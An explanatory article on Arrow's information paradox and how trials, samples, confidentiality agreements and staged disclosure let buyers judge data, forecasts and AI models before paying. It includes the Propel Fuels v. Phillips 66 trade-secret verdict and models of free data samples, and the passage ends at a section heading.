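# Arrow's information paradox and trials before purchase in the sale of data and AI models

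## Why a buyer of information cannot inspect it first

Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it. It is also called the disclosure paradox or the buyer's inspection paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow stated it in one sentence of *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), a chapter on how economies pay for research.

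Arrow was writing about inventions, but the same difficulty now affects the sale of AI models and the datasets used to train them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists a licence from News Corp to OpenAI worth more than 250 million dollars over five years, and one from Reddit to Google worth about 60 million dollars a year.

### Arrow's argument

Arrow asked whether competitive markets put the right amount of effort into invention. He thought they put in too little, partly because information is an awkward commodity. It can be expensive to discover but costs very little to pass on.

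The owner of a discovery starts with a monopoly, but any buyer can end it by reproducing the information and passing it on. The owner could keep the discovery secret and use it alone, but that would waste much of its value, since other people may be better placed to exploit it. Arrow thought the law could help only in part, because using information productively reveals some of it, and employees who change firms take it with them.

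Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot judge a piece of information before seeing it, because "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has in effect acquired it for nothing. Buyers who cannot inspect the information must use a cruder guide, and Arrow gave the example of the average value of that class of information in past experience. If the same item is worth different amounts to different people, buyers who rely on the average will buy the wrong amount, and the information will go to the wrong people.

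Arrow allowed one exception. If the seller keeps property rights in the *use* of the information, as with a patent, the buyer can inspect it freely. *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information* (Leppälä, 2013) points out that a patent removes the inventor's reason for hiding an invention but doesn't make an undisclosed invention easier to value. But people also trade news, weather forecasts, market information and databases every day, often without an enforceable right of this kind.

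The paradox arises because a person who has learned something cannot give the knowledge back, and because information costs almost nothing to copy. A used car has neither property, so a buyer can test-drive it and return it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the extreme example of an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB will not buy names it cannot verify, but once it has heard them, it has no reason to pay.

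Whether the seller should worry more about what the buyer learns or what the buyer copies depends on the goods. A shopkeeper who hears "demand will be high next season" has the whole forecast and needs no copy. A buyer can't memorise a million medical images by looking through them, so the seller of a large dataset worries mainly about the file. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas stress that inspecting data can give the buyer a perfect replica, whereas inspecting physical goods gives only knowledge of them. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because an engineer can let a buyer measure something about a file while blocking the download, but can't make a shopkeeper forget a forecast.

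### What a forecast is worth to a shop

The value of information is how much better a buyer's decisions are likely to turn out with the information than without it. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) defines it as the best payoff the buyer can expect after receiving the information, averaged over everything it might turn out to be, minus the best payoff the buyer can expect now. This value depends on the information, what the buyer already believes and the decision the buyer faces.

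A shop is deciding whether to stock an item for one season. Demand will be high with probability 0.4. Stocking the item gains 100 if demand is high and loses 60 if it is low, and not stocking it gains nothing. Without a forecast, the shop stocks the item, because doing so gains 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 on average.

Now a forecaster offers a prediction that is right 80% of the time, whichever way demand goes. Four things can happen, with these probabilities:

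| | Demand is high | Demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of high demand | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Forecast of low demand | 0.08 | 0.48 |

If the forecast is for high demand, the shop should stock the item, which contributes 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 60 = 24.8. If the forecast is for low demand, stocking the item would contribute 0.08 × 100 − 0.48 × 60 = −20.8, so the shop should not stock it, which contributes zero. The decision is worth 24.8 with the forecast and 4 without it, so the shop should pay at most the difference, 20.8, for the forecast.

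The same calculation works for any level of accuracy. If the forecast is right a fraction *a* of the time, a shop that follows it expects 76*a* − 36, which is 76*a* − 40 more than it expects without the forecast. A perfect forecast is worth 36. For a coin flip this difference is negative, so the shop does better to ignore it, and its value is zero. A forecast that is right 52% of the time is also worth zero, even though it carries some information. After a forecast of low demand, the chance of high demand falls from 40% to about 38%, and stocking still pays at anything above 37.5%. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the general point that a signal can change a person's beliefs and still have no value for a particular decision.

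Now suppose the shop cannot tell a good forecaster from one who flips a coin, and thinks the two equally likely. It expects a forecast from this seller to be right 65% of the time, so the formula gives 76 × 0.65 − 40 = 9.4. This is 1 less than half of the 20.8 for a forecaster known to be good, because the shop will also follow the coin flips, which leaves it 2 worse off than simply stocking the item.

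So the shop pays at most 9.4. Suppose the good forecaster has to survey customers, at a cost of 15 per forecast. A sale at any price between 15 and 20.8 would leave both sides better off, but the shop will not pay that much, so the good forecaster leaves the market. The coin-flipper stays because flipping a coin costs nothing. Once the shop works out that only the coin-flipper is left, it will pay nothing.

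Economists call this adverse selection. Sellers of good products leave a market because buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only an average price. The classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars ("lemons" is American slang for bad ones). Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of *p* (up to 2), only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p*. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the average value falls in proportion, so no cars sell. Akerlof concluded that dishonesty does harm by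 preventing honest trade as well as by cheating buyers.

Arrow's buyer, like Akerlof's, judges an item by the average value of its class. The paradox rules out the obvious remedy of inspecting the information first, because a buyer who has seen it already has it.

In the shop example, the shop needs to know how accurate the forecaster is before paying, but it does not need to see the forecast. The seller can reveal that accuracy without losing the sale. A trial is any arrangement that lets a buyer learn something about the goods before committing to pay, and a good one shows the accuracy while withholding the forecast. The easiest trial for a forecaster to offer is a record of old forecasts. A prediction of last spring's demand is useless for stocking shelves, but the shop can check it against what happened.

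Even a short record can raise what the shop will pay. Suppose the seller shows ten past forecasts, eight of them correct. A forecaster with 80% accuracy is about 6.9 times as likely as a coin-flipper to produce that record, so a shop that began at even odds now puts the chance that the forecaster is the good one at about 87%. The most it will pay rises from 9.4 to 17.9, which covers the cost of the survey. With a longer record, the price can climb towards 20.8.

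*Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) models an agent who can prove her competence to a firm only by revealing some of what she knows. This exposes her to hold-up, in which the firm uses what she has already revealed to force worse terms or avoid paying. She can limit this risk by releasing the information gradually. Under some conditions, she does best to give part of it away at the start and sell the rest in small pieces. Even then, she collects only part of its value unless a third party steps in.

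### What a buyer can know in advance

Leppälä objects that if Arrow's sentence were literally true, and nobody could value information before having it, nobody could sensibly ask a question without already knowing the answer. But people sometimes know what they do not know, and a seller can usually explain what a piece of information is about without giving it away. The shopkeeper, for example, can work out before hearing any of the forecast that perfect knowledge of next season's demand would be worth 36 to her. So demand for undisclosed information exists, and it has a definite size.

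Leppälä calls this first quantity relevance. He grants that the strict paradox still holds in special cases, where describing the information amounts to disclosing it. He gives the artificial example of a string of binary digits that one can describe only by reading it out, and the more realistic examples of business ideas and screenplays, where a useful summary may give away the central idea.

The buyer is still unsure of the seller's capability, which is the probability that the seller knows the fact, and reliability, which is the probability that the seller will pass it on honestly once paid. The buyer should pay at most the relevance multiplied by both probabilities, minus an allowance for the harm of acting on false information.

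The shop's numbers fit this exactly. A forecaster who knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin will be right 80% of the time. Full knowledge is worth 36 and following a coin flip costs 2, so the price is 0.6 × 36 − 0.4 × 2 = 20.8, as before. If the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to pass on what she knows or to make up an answer at random, the chance of getting an informed answer halves to 0.3, and the price falls to 0.3 × 36 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.4.

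That is the same 9.4 the shop would pay when it could not tell the good forecaster from the coin-flipper. I think Leppälä is right to object that the demand exists, but it can still be too small to keep a good seller in business. He says the price can fall to zero when a seller can show capability only by disclosing everything. Sellers often have other ways to show it, and he mentions visible spending on research, reputation, credentials and partial disclosure.

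Reliability depends on what the seller stands to gain or lose. Leppälä considers a market of rival firms that could all use the same discovery. A firm that has bought the discovery would lose some of its advantage by reselling it truthfully to a competitor, so it has an incentive to sell false information instead. Competitors can foresee this and buy from the original seller. This lets the original seller keep a monopoly without a patent, so buyers' difficulty in judging information partly solves the problem of easy copying. The result assumes that a seller with nothing to gain or lose by lying will tell the truth, and Leppälä concedes that no trade would take place without that assumption.

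### Why datasets and models are harder to judge

The shopkeeper could work out the relevance of a forecast because she knew exactly what she would do with a correct one. A developer buying a dataset often cannot work out its relevance, because the developer wants a better model, and how much the dataset will improve the model depends on the data already used to train it.

A second forecast can be worth much less than the first. Suppose the shop already has the 80% forecast, and another seller offers one that is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes. The second forecast changes the shop's decision only when the first predicted low demand and the second predicts high demand. The two then cancel out, and the probability of high demand returns to its original 0.4, where stocking barely pays. The second forecast therefore adds only 0.64 to the shop's expected profit, compared with 20.8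 for the first.

The interaction is harder to see with training data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) describes two AI companies, each with a classifier that screens a model's responses for harmful content. Company A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Company B's wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. If half of all responses are harmful, both classifiers are 70% accurate. But a dataset that eliminated only the false alarms would raise A's accuracy by ten percentage points and B's by eight. Accuracy alone, the figure most companies would quote, therefore does not determine what either company should pay for the dataset.

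The value of a dataset also depends on how the buyer combines it with an existing model. Huang and colleagues consider a dataset that corrects all of the missed harmful responses and 55% of the false alarms. Adding it to A's original classifier raises accuracy from 70% to 95.5%. But A can first reset its classifier to let everything through. This lowers its accuracy to 50%, but every error is then a missed harmful response, so adding the dataset raises accuracy to 100%. A seller who saw only the original classifier would underestimate the dataset's value to A.

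Sellers may know as little as buyers about how useful their data will be. For *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) did fieldwork in China between 2022 and 2025, including more than 30 interviews and a period in which one of them worked at the research institute of the Shanghai Data Exchange. They found that trade in valuable data often doesn't fit Akerlof's model, in which the seller knows the quality and the buyer does not, because hospitals and other holders frequently have no idea what their data would do for a particular developer. Start-ups with little data valued an extra batch of images more highly than established firms with plenty of their own did.

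Buyers in that market responded much as Arrow predicted. They "price the dataset by pricing the seller", as Zhang and Zhu put it, and pay more for images from higher-ranked hospitals. Rank is informative because better hospitals tend to have standard imaging procedures, fuller records and more of the rare cases that medical AI needs. But it reflects the average for hospitals of that rank, so a lower-ranked hospital with an unusually good collection will struggle to get a price that reflects its quality.

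A buyer can instead run a test. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) describes a typical one, using the example of a bank-style fraud detector. The buyer trains the model on its best existing inputs and measures the model's performance on cases kept out of training, then adds the new inputs, retrains and measures again. The dataset's value is the improvement divided by the dataset's cost relative to the typical candidate's, or zero if the improvement is negative or too small to distinguish from chance.

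The method is sensible, but the buyer needs the data to run it, which brings back the paradox. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. A survey of 75 data marketplaces found that in almost all of them a buyer had to decide from a description, a price and sometimes an out-of-date sample. In principle, testing each dataset once is not enough either, because datasets overlap and complement each other. A buyer choosing among ten has 1,023 possible purchases to compare. The algorithms in *Try Before You Buy* aim to choose well after testing each dataset separately, which would take only ten tests in this case.

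*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) describes developers of large language models who must accept or reject each dataset as a whole, on a limited budget and without knowing how it will affect the finished model.

A buyer who skips the test and trusts the seller's description invites exaggeration. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) study a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity from samples. *V* measures how noisy a provider's samples are for that purpose, so *n* samples leave an error of about *V*/*n*. The buyer ranks providers by price times *V*, which is the cost of a unit of information. A provider who charges 3 per sample with a *V* of 1 beats one who charges 1 with a *V* of 4. The buyer pays the winner a price per sample that raises its score to the runner-up's, and orders fewer samples when they are better.

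This works if the buyer knows *V*. If the buyer relies on the provider's word, a provider who reports half the true figure collects the same total payment for half as many samples, and the buyer gets twice the error it expected. Hu and colleagues address this by testing the delivered samples and voiding the contract if they fall too far short of the claim. If the order is large, even a lenient test removes most of the incentive to understate *V*. But the buyer already has the samples when the test is run, and sellers of easily copied goods will want some assurance about what happens to them if the contract is voided.

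Trained models raise the same difficulties more sharply. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so whoever has the weights has the model. To find out whether it suits the job, a buyer has to test it on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. Either the buyer must get the weights or the seller must get the examples. A buyer who has the weights no longer needs the seller. A seller who gets the examples instead can train the model on them, which raises its test score without improving it on anything else.

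Performance tests cannot reveal some properties of data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point to its legal status, including whether the seller had the right to license it and whether the people it describes gave valid consent. A buyer could be sued over a dataset even if it doubled a model's accuracy.

### Four questions about any trial

Sellers have offered many kinds of trial. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) found that free samples were by far the most common. It also found sandboxes, controlled computing environments where a buyer can test data but cannot copy it out.

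The shop wanted to know how accurate the forecaster was, and a record of old forecasts came close to showing that. A trial may instead measure something only related to what the buyer wants to know. The buyers in Zhang and Zhu's fieldwork asked for extracts before signing, but they were often paying for the number of rare cases in the full collection, which is hard to judge from an extract.

Trials differ in who holds the data or model. Under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer holds it and promises not to misuse it, so the seller's protection is the ability to sue. In a sandbox, it stays with the marketplace or the seller. Keeping it there protects the seller, but the buyer may have to rely on someone else's account of the test.

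A buyer could take the value without paying, most obviously by keeping a copy. The buyer could also train a model on the data during the trial, then delete the data as agreed and keep the model. If the information is short enough to remember, the buyer can keep it just by reading it.

A seller can make the trial look better than the goods by choosing which record to show. A coin-flipper has only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten forecasts right, the record that nearly doubled what the shop would pay. But if a coin-flipper secretly keeps twenty separate records and shows the shop only the best one, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will be at least that good.

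## Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement: Propel Fuels and Phillips 66

In the simplest trial, the seller shows the buyer everything under a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, and sues if the buyer misuses the information.

Propel Fuels is a small Californian company that sells renewable diesel and E85, a fuel made mostly of ethanol. In 2017 Phillips 66, a large American oil company, wanted to sell renewable diesel in California and considered buying Propel. It inspected Propel's business under an NDA, dropped the purchase and entered the market itself. The fullest account is Judge Michael Markman's *Order re Exemplary Damages; Interest; and Case Management Issues* (2025), which he wrote in the Superior Court of California, County of Alameda, after a jury had found for Propel.

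### What Phillips 66 saw and did

The companies signed the NDA in September 2017 and, in December, a letter of intent with a preliminary price of $55.8 million. In March 2018 Phillips 66 made a conditional bid of $40 million, plus up to $25 million for Propel's managers if they met targets after the sale. Propel agreed not to negotiate with anyone else while Phillips 66 carried out due diligence, a buyer's inspection before completing a purchase.

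Phillips 66 staff opened Propel's data store more than 6,300 times and downloaded 2,768 records. They received financial data and information about which station sites suited Propel's fuels. One senior adviser wrote in May 2018 that Phillips 66 was "buying a ten-year head start in renewables".

A week later Nick Dombalis, the executive supervising the purchase, told his superior that Phillips 66 should not buy Propel. He noted that Propel was short of cash and had few alternatives, and that Phillips 66 knew much more than it had four months earlier. Yet on 27 June he assured Propel that the purchase needed only the chairman's approval. Phillips 66 ended the talks on Friday 24 August. The following Monday, Dombalis's team notified California's regulators that the company planned to enter the market.

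A company in this position can hand the new project to a "clean team" of people who never saw the other side's secrets. Phillips 66 executives knew of the practice but kept the same staff on the project, and the staff tried to delete Propel's name and data from their spreadsheets. In September one of them sent Dombalis a financial model for the new business that still contained some of Propel's figures.

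Phillips 66 denies any wrongdoing. At trial it gave other reasons for dropping the purchase, including the cost of installing new pumps and tanks, regulatory hurdles and doubts about Propel's chief executive. Markman found these reasons unpersuasive.

### The verdict and the appeal

Propel sued in February 2022 under California's trade secrets law. It asked for 1 billion dollars, according to Argus Media's *Jury rules against P66 in trade secret case* (2024). On 16 October 2024 the jury found that Phillips 66 had misappropriated dozens of trade secrets, and awarded Propel 604.9 million dollars. The award was the jury's estimate of what Phillips 66 had gained, and was about fifteen times the price Phillips 66 had offered for the whole company.

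The jury also found the conduct willful and malicious, which allowed Judge Markman to add exemplary damages, a punishment on top of the main award. Propel asked for the legal maximum of twice the main award, about 1.2 billion dollars. Markman added 195 million, three times the 65 million that Phillips 66 had offered to Propel and its managers combined.

The final judgment of August 2025 came to 833 million dollars, including interest from the date of the verdict, according to *Contingencies and Commitments*, a note to Phillips 66's annual accounts (Phillips 66, 2026). Markman refused a new trial that October. He considered the jury's findings well supported, according to *Phillips 66 Can't Undo $805M Trade Secrets Trial Loss* (Salvatore, 2025). Phillips 66 gave notice of appeal in November but had still not filed its opening brief in spring 2026. Interest was then accruing at 10% a year,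 or roughly 228,000 dollars a day.

### What the agreement could and could not do

Propel won without suing for breach of the NDA, which served instead as evidence that Phillips 66 had a duty to keep Propel's information secret. A breach claim would have been worth far less, because the NDA barred both sides from recovering lost profits or punitive damages. Phillips 66 argued that this clause also ruled out the judge's extra award. Judge Markman disagreed, because California's Supreme Court had confirmed in April 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury.

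Propel therefore won its damages under trade secrets law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. A seller whose information does not meet that definition can rely only on the contract.

Propel still had to prove that Phillips 66 used its information. It could do so largely because Phillips 66 left so much evidence, including internal emails and leftover figures in spreadsheets. A clean team would have left much less. But Markman also found that Propel's information had persuaded Phillips 66 that the business was worth entering, and a clean team offers little protection against that. An executive who learns from a secret that a market is profitable uses the secret in deciding to enter, even if a clean team then builds the business.

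A developer who kept only a model trained on the seller's data could be even harder to catch, because the developer's files would not include a spreadsheet of the seller's numbers.

The verdict also came more than six years after the talks ended. In the meantime, Propel nearly defaulted on its loans and struggled to negotiate with other partners, who wondered why the deal had failed. A buyer who inspects a company and walks away can thus lower the company's value to everyone else, even if the inspection found nothing wrong.

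Propel's account, published in Biobased Diesel, describes more than two years of pretrial proceedings and a five-week trial with 31 witnesses, ten of them experts. Few companies would pay for that much litigation over a dataset worth $100,000, and a buyer can work this out in advance.

Markman thought the total was more than enough to make large companies behave, but a rough calculation suggests it may not be. If the jury's figure is right, Phillips 66 gained 604.9 million dollars from the misuse, which cost it 799.9 million before interest. A buyer facing the same sums would expect to gain from misuse if it thought its chance of losing in court was below about 76%. The maximum award would have lowered that threshold to about 33%. The calculation leaves out interest, legal fees and damage to reputation, all of which make misuse less attractive.

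### Telling everything and selling silence

Propel could rely on the law, but Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, consider an inventor who has little money and no legal protection, and whose invention is easy to copy. She could negotiate a contract before revealing the invention, but they found that she could also reveal it first, negotiate afterwards and still expect a sizeable share of its value.

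The inventor has leverage because she can tell a rival. Suppose firm A has heard the whole idea and has paid nothing. The idea is worth 100 to A if no other firm knows it. If firm B learns it too, competition reduces its value to 30 for each firm. A will therefore pay up to 70 for the inventor's silence. B would pay up to 30 for the idea, provided the inventor agrees terms with B before disclosing it. Any price between 30 and 70 leaves both A and the inventor better off than if she went to B.

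A's payment should depend on A staying the only firm with the idea, because an inventor who had already been paid could sell to B as well. Suppose A owes her 70 at the end of the year only if no rival has appeared. She would then lose 70 by telling B and gain at most 30. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) notes that contracts of this kind depend on what happens in the market and not on how much knowledge changes hands. The inventor still needs a court to enforce the payment, but the court only has to check whether a rival has appeared, whereas Propel had to prove where Phillips 66's ideas came from.

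The threat fails if competition doesn't reduce the idea's value enough. Suppose the idea is worth 60 to each firm when both have it. A will then pay only 40 for silence, while B will pay up to 60 to hear the idea, so the inventor earns more by telling B, and A keeps the idea without paying. The threat works only if the idea is worth more to one firm alone than to both firms combined.

It also fails if no rival can use the idea, if A can establish itself before a rival catches up, or if the seller is not free to disclose the idea to a rival. Propel had promised to negotiate only with Phillips 66, so it could not approach a competitor while Phillips 66 was learning the business. Even without that promise, giving its records to another oil company would have created a second large competitor for Propel. A dataset owner who plans to license the same data to every developer cannot charge one of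 them for keeping it from the others.

A seller can sometimes rely on two buyers to restrain each other. Anton and Yao describe a model by Biais and Perotti in which an inventor has to reveal an idea to two experts and goes ahead only if both approve. An expert who steals the idea still needs the other's opinion, and the other could then steal it too.

### Giving away a part

A seller can give away part of what she knows and charge for the rest. *The sale of ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models the free part as a signal of how much she has left. The buyer can use that part without paying, but a seller who knows little would have too little left to sell if she gave much away.

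Suppose a seller's know-how would save a manufacturer 100, and she reveals a part that saves 40. A seller whose know-how saves only 10 could not reveal that much. If the manufacturer concludes that she has more to reveal, it will pay for the remaining 60, because it cannot get those savings from what it has already seen.

However, a seller whose know-how was worth exactly 40 could reveal all of it and pretend to have more. Anton and Yao found that both the success of partial disclosure and the seller's earnings depend heavily on her wealth.

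In a simplified example, the buyer pays in advance for the undisclosed part. If that part is worthless, the buyer has a 50% chance of finding out, and the seller must then return the price and hand over her savings. A cheat who charges 60 is equally likely to gain 60 or lose her savings, so cheating is unprofitable only if she has at least 60 in savings. A buyer therefore has reason to trust a seller who has that much. A seller with savings of only 20 can credibly charge no more than 20, however good her know-how is.

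This puts a poor seller at a disadvantage. She needs no savings to threaten to tell a rival, so that approach may suit her better, provided there is a rival.

### Selling proof in instalments

A simple version of Hörner and Skrzypacz's model shows why a seller does best to prove her competence gradually.

A firm is considering a project that gains 100 if the seller's method works and loses 100 if it does not. The firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so without more information the project's expected value is zero. A test that showed whether the method works would be worth 50, because half the time the firm would gain 100 and otherwise it would drop the project. The firm must pay before the test, since afterwards it would have no reason to.

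The seller can earn more by splitting the proof in two. Suppose a method that works always passes the first test, and one that doesn't passes a third of the time. A pass raises the firm's confidence to 75%, which makes the project worth 50 on average. The method will pass two-thirds of the time, so the firm will pay 33.3 for the first test.

The second test removes the remaining uncertainty. Before it, the firm expects to gain 50 from the project but has a one-in-four chance of losing 100. Removing that risk is worth 25, so the firm pays again. A seller whose method works collects 58.3 in total, compared with 50 for a single test.

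The firm pays 50 on average either way. With instalments it stops paying sellers who fail the first test, so more of the money goes to sellers whose methods work. Splitting the proof into ever smaller tests takes this further:

| How the seller releases the proof | A seller whose method works collects | A seller whose method fails collects, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive test | 50 | 50 |
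| Two tests | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Very many small tests | 69.3 | 30.7 |

Either side can stop at any point. If the firm refuses to pay, the seller runs no more tests. If the seller takes a payment and then refuses to run the test, the firm assumes her method doesn't work and pays nothing more.

The model also explains why she might give the first piece away. Suppose the firm initially thinks the method has a 25% chance of working. A single decisive test is then worth 25. She could instead start with a free test that, if the method passes, raises the firm's confidence to 50%. The firm would not pay for that test, because even after a pass it would only expect to break even on the project. But after a pass, a decisive test is worth 50, and she can collect more by selling it in instalments. A method that works will always pass the free test, so a seller who has one at least doubles what she collects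 by offering it.

Propel relied on a conditional bid when it opened its records to Phillips 66. If it had charged a fee for each batch of documents, it would have been paid something even though Phillips 66 withdrew, but a small company short of cash may not have been able to insist on a fee.

### Deals that never form

Confidentiality agreements can also put buyers off. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting skeptical buyers*, try to explain why sellers often waive confidentiality rights that could protect them. A buyer who doubts that an idea is good has little reason to risk a lawsuit just to hear it, so the seller gives up protection to get more buyers to listen.

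Other sellers avoid the buyers who could best use their ideas. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition*, studied some 1,600 start-ups seeking funding to see when they accepted investment from the investment arms of established companies. Start-ups were less likely to accept it from a company in their own industry in industries where the law protects inventions poorly, and more likely to where protection is strong.

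A company in the same industry is often the best judge of an invention and the best placed to copy it. Dushnitsky and Shaver concluded that fear of imitation keeps founders away from these companies when the law offers little protection. They observed which deals formed, not what founders were thinking, but the reversal supports their explanation, because founders who simply disliked taking money from competitors would have avoided them in both kinds of industry.

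## Free data samples as evidence of quality

A seller of data can give away a few records and let the buyer judge the rest by them, instead of opening everything to the buyer under a confidentiality agreement. If the sample is small, the seller loses little when the buyer walks away. But a free sample can lose her the sale or make it smaller, and it is good evidence of quality only if she did not choose the records in it.

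### A market with free samples

Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, model a buyer who wants to estimate an unknown number, such as the average income in a city. Several sellers can supply measurements of it. All the measurements are right on average, but some sellers' are noisier than others'. A seller's variance, the average squared distance between her measurements and the true number, is either low or high. The market works in four stages:

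1. Each seller promises a number of free samples, from zero up to some maximum. She does not yet know who the buyer will be or how good her data will be for that buyer's purpose.
2. A buyer arrives. Each seller learns the variance of her data for this buyer, and what each sample will cost her to supply. The buyer knows neither.
3. Each seller hands over the samples she promised and reports her cost, truthfully or not.
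4. The buyer estimates each seller's variance from her samples, picks one seller and buys from her.

The buyer can see how far apart a seller's measurements are, even though it does not know the true number and so cannot check whether any of them is right. If they lie close together, her variance is probably low. One measurement has no spread, so no seller may promise exactly one. Suppose the variance is either 1 (good data) or 4 (bad data), the buyer starts out thinking these equally likely, and a seller gives five samples. If the variance within the sample is 1, the buyer becomes 78% sure that her data are good. If it is 4, the buyer is only 4% sure. A seller whose true variance is 4 still has about a 24% chance of giving samples that make her data look more likely good than bad.

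The buyer then compares the sellers. Write σ̄² for the variance the buyer expects from a seller, which is the average of the two possible variances, weighted by how likely the buyer now thinks each one is. Write *c* for the cost per sample that she reports. The buyer picks the seller with the lowest σ̄² × ψ(*c*), where ψ is the "virtual cost":

ψ(*c*) = *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

Here *F*(*c*) is the probability that a seller's cost is *c* or less, and *f*(*c*) is the probability density at *c*, which measures how common costs near *c* are. The second term is there because a seller with a low cost could report a higher one. The buyer has to leave her enough profit that she does best by reporting her true cost. The buyer pays ψ for each sample, averaged over a seller's possible costs.

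Buying *n* samples leaves an expected squared error of σ̄²/*n*, as it did for Hu and colleagues' buyer, who ranked providers by price times noise. To reach a given error, the buyer must therefore spend an amount proportional to σ̄²ψ, where ψ is the price per sample. Splitting the order between two sellers would mean spending some of the money on the worse bargain.

How much to buy depends on λ, the weight the buyer puts on money compared with error. The buyer wants to make σ̄²/*n* + λψ*n* as small as possible. The best quantity is

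*n*\* = σ̄/√(λψ)

where σ̄ is the square root of σ̄². The buyer rounds *n*\* down to a whole number.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Then *F*(*c*) is *c* − 1 and *f*(*c*) is 1, so ψ(*c*) is 2*c* − 1, and a seller whose cost is 1.5 has a virtual cost of 2. Let λ be 0.01. If the buyer thinks variances of 1 and 4 are equally likely, σ̄² is 2.5 and *n*\* is 11.2, so it buys 11 samples. If the seller has convinced the buyer that her variance is 1, *n*\* is 7.07 and it buys 7. The buyer needs fewer samples of better data to reach the accuracy it wants, so a seller who proves her data are good may sell less.

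Proving high quality with free samples also makes a seller more likely to be chosen, since the lowest score wins. Without samples, her score is 2.5 × 2 = 5. Proving high quality lowers it to 2, below the 2.5 minimum for a rival who gives no samples. If her samples instead prove that her variance is 4, her score rises to 8, and she is sure to lose to a rival who gives no samples, whose score is at most 7.5.

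### When sellers give nothing

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, there are variances and starting beliefs for which it is an equilibrium for no seller to offer free samples. In that equilibrium, no seller gains by being the only one to offer them.

The rules above show why. The table compares a seller's profits when she gives no samples with her profits when she gives enough to settle the question of her quality, assuming her rivals give none. Costs and λ are as before, and the two variances are equally likely. Profits are averaged over everything she does not know when she makes her promise, ignoring rounding.

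| Possible variances | Sellers in the market | Profit if she gives nothing | Profit if she proves her quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| 1 or 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1 or 400 | 2 | 17.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 or 400 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 or 400 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

When the variance might be 400, a buyer who has seen no samples orders about 100 data points to be safe. If a seller's samples prove that her data has a variance of 1, the buyer orders only 7. With a single rival, an even chance of the large order is worth far more to her than a certain small one. Samples may also reveal a high variance, and the buyer will then usually go elsewhere. With ten sellers, her chance of winning the large order is only one in ten, and offering samples becomes the better choice. If the gap between good and bad data were even wider, withholding samples would again be more profitable.

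Partial evidence of quality can be better for the seller than no evidence or full proof. With one rival and variances of 1 or 4, samples that left the buyer 75% sure one way or the other would earn her 1.97 on average, slightly more than either alternative.

Because sellers decide whether to promise samples before they know how good their data will be, the buyer learns nothing about quality when a seller gives none. If a seller already knew the quality of her data, and the buyer knew that she knew, giving no samples would suggest that her data was bad. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with showing that such a seller ends up disclosing everything.

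### When every seller gives the maximum

The second theorem gives the opposite result. If the variances, costs and beliefs are fixed and there are enough sellers, there is an equilibrium in which every seller gives the maximum number of samples. If the buyer follows the rules above, this is the only equilibrium.

The proof relies on a limit to how good a small sample can look. Even if all of a seller's *m* samples were identical, the variance the buyer expects from her could not fall below

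σ_L² + (σ_H² − σ_L²) / (1 + (μ/(1 − μ)) × (σ_H/σ_L)^(*m*−1))

where σ_L² and σ_H² are the low and high variances and μ is the buyer's starting probability that her data are good. With variances of 1 and 4 and even odds, the limit is 2 for two samples, 1.33 for four and 1.18 for five.

If sellers can give at most five samples, a seller who gives four can never look better than 1.33, however good her data are. This rarely matters with two or three rivals, but with a hundred, one of them almost certainly has both a low cost and five samples that look better than any four could. A seller's chance of being chosen if she gives fewer than five therefore shrinks exponentially as rivals are added. If she also gives five, her chance is one divided by the number of sellers, which shrinks much more slowly.

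Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also simulated markets of two to ten sellers, each able to give up to five free samples. They varied the standard deviation of the noise in bad data from 2 to 300 times that in good data. With ten sellers, the only equilibrium they found, at any noise ratio, was for every seller to give all five samples. With few sellers and bad data much noisier than good data, they found equilibria in which no seller gave any. Between these extremes, for every number of sellers from two to nine, there were markets in which every seller gave two.

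With five sellers and a ratio between 140 and 250, giving nothing and giving two were both equilibria. At a ratio of 140, the variances differ by a factor of almost 20,000, so the worse dataset is closer to noise than to ordinary data. Sellers of similar datasets will probably give some data away if the other assumptions hold.

### Buyers who live off free samples

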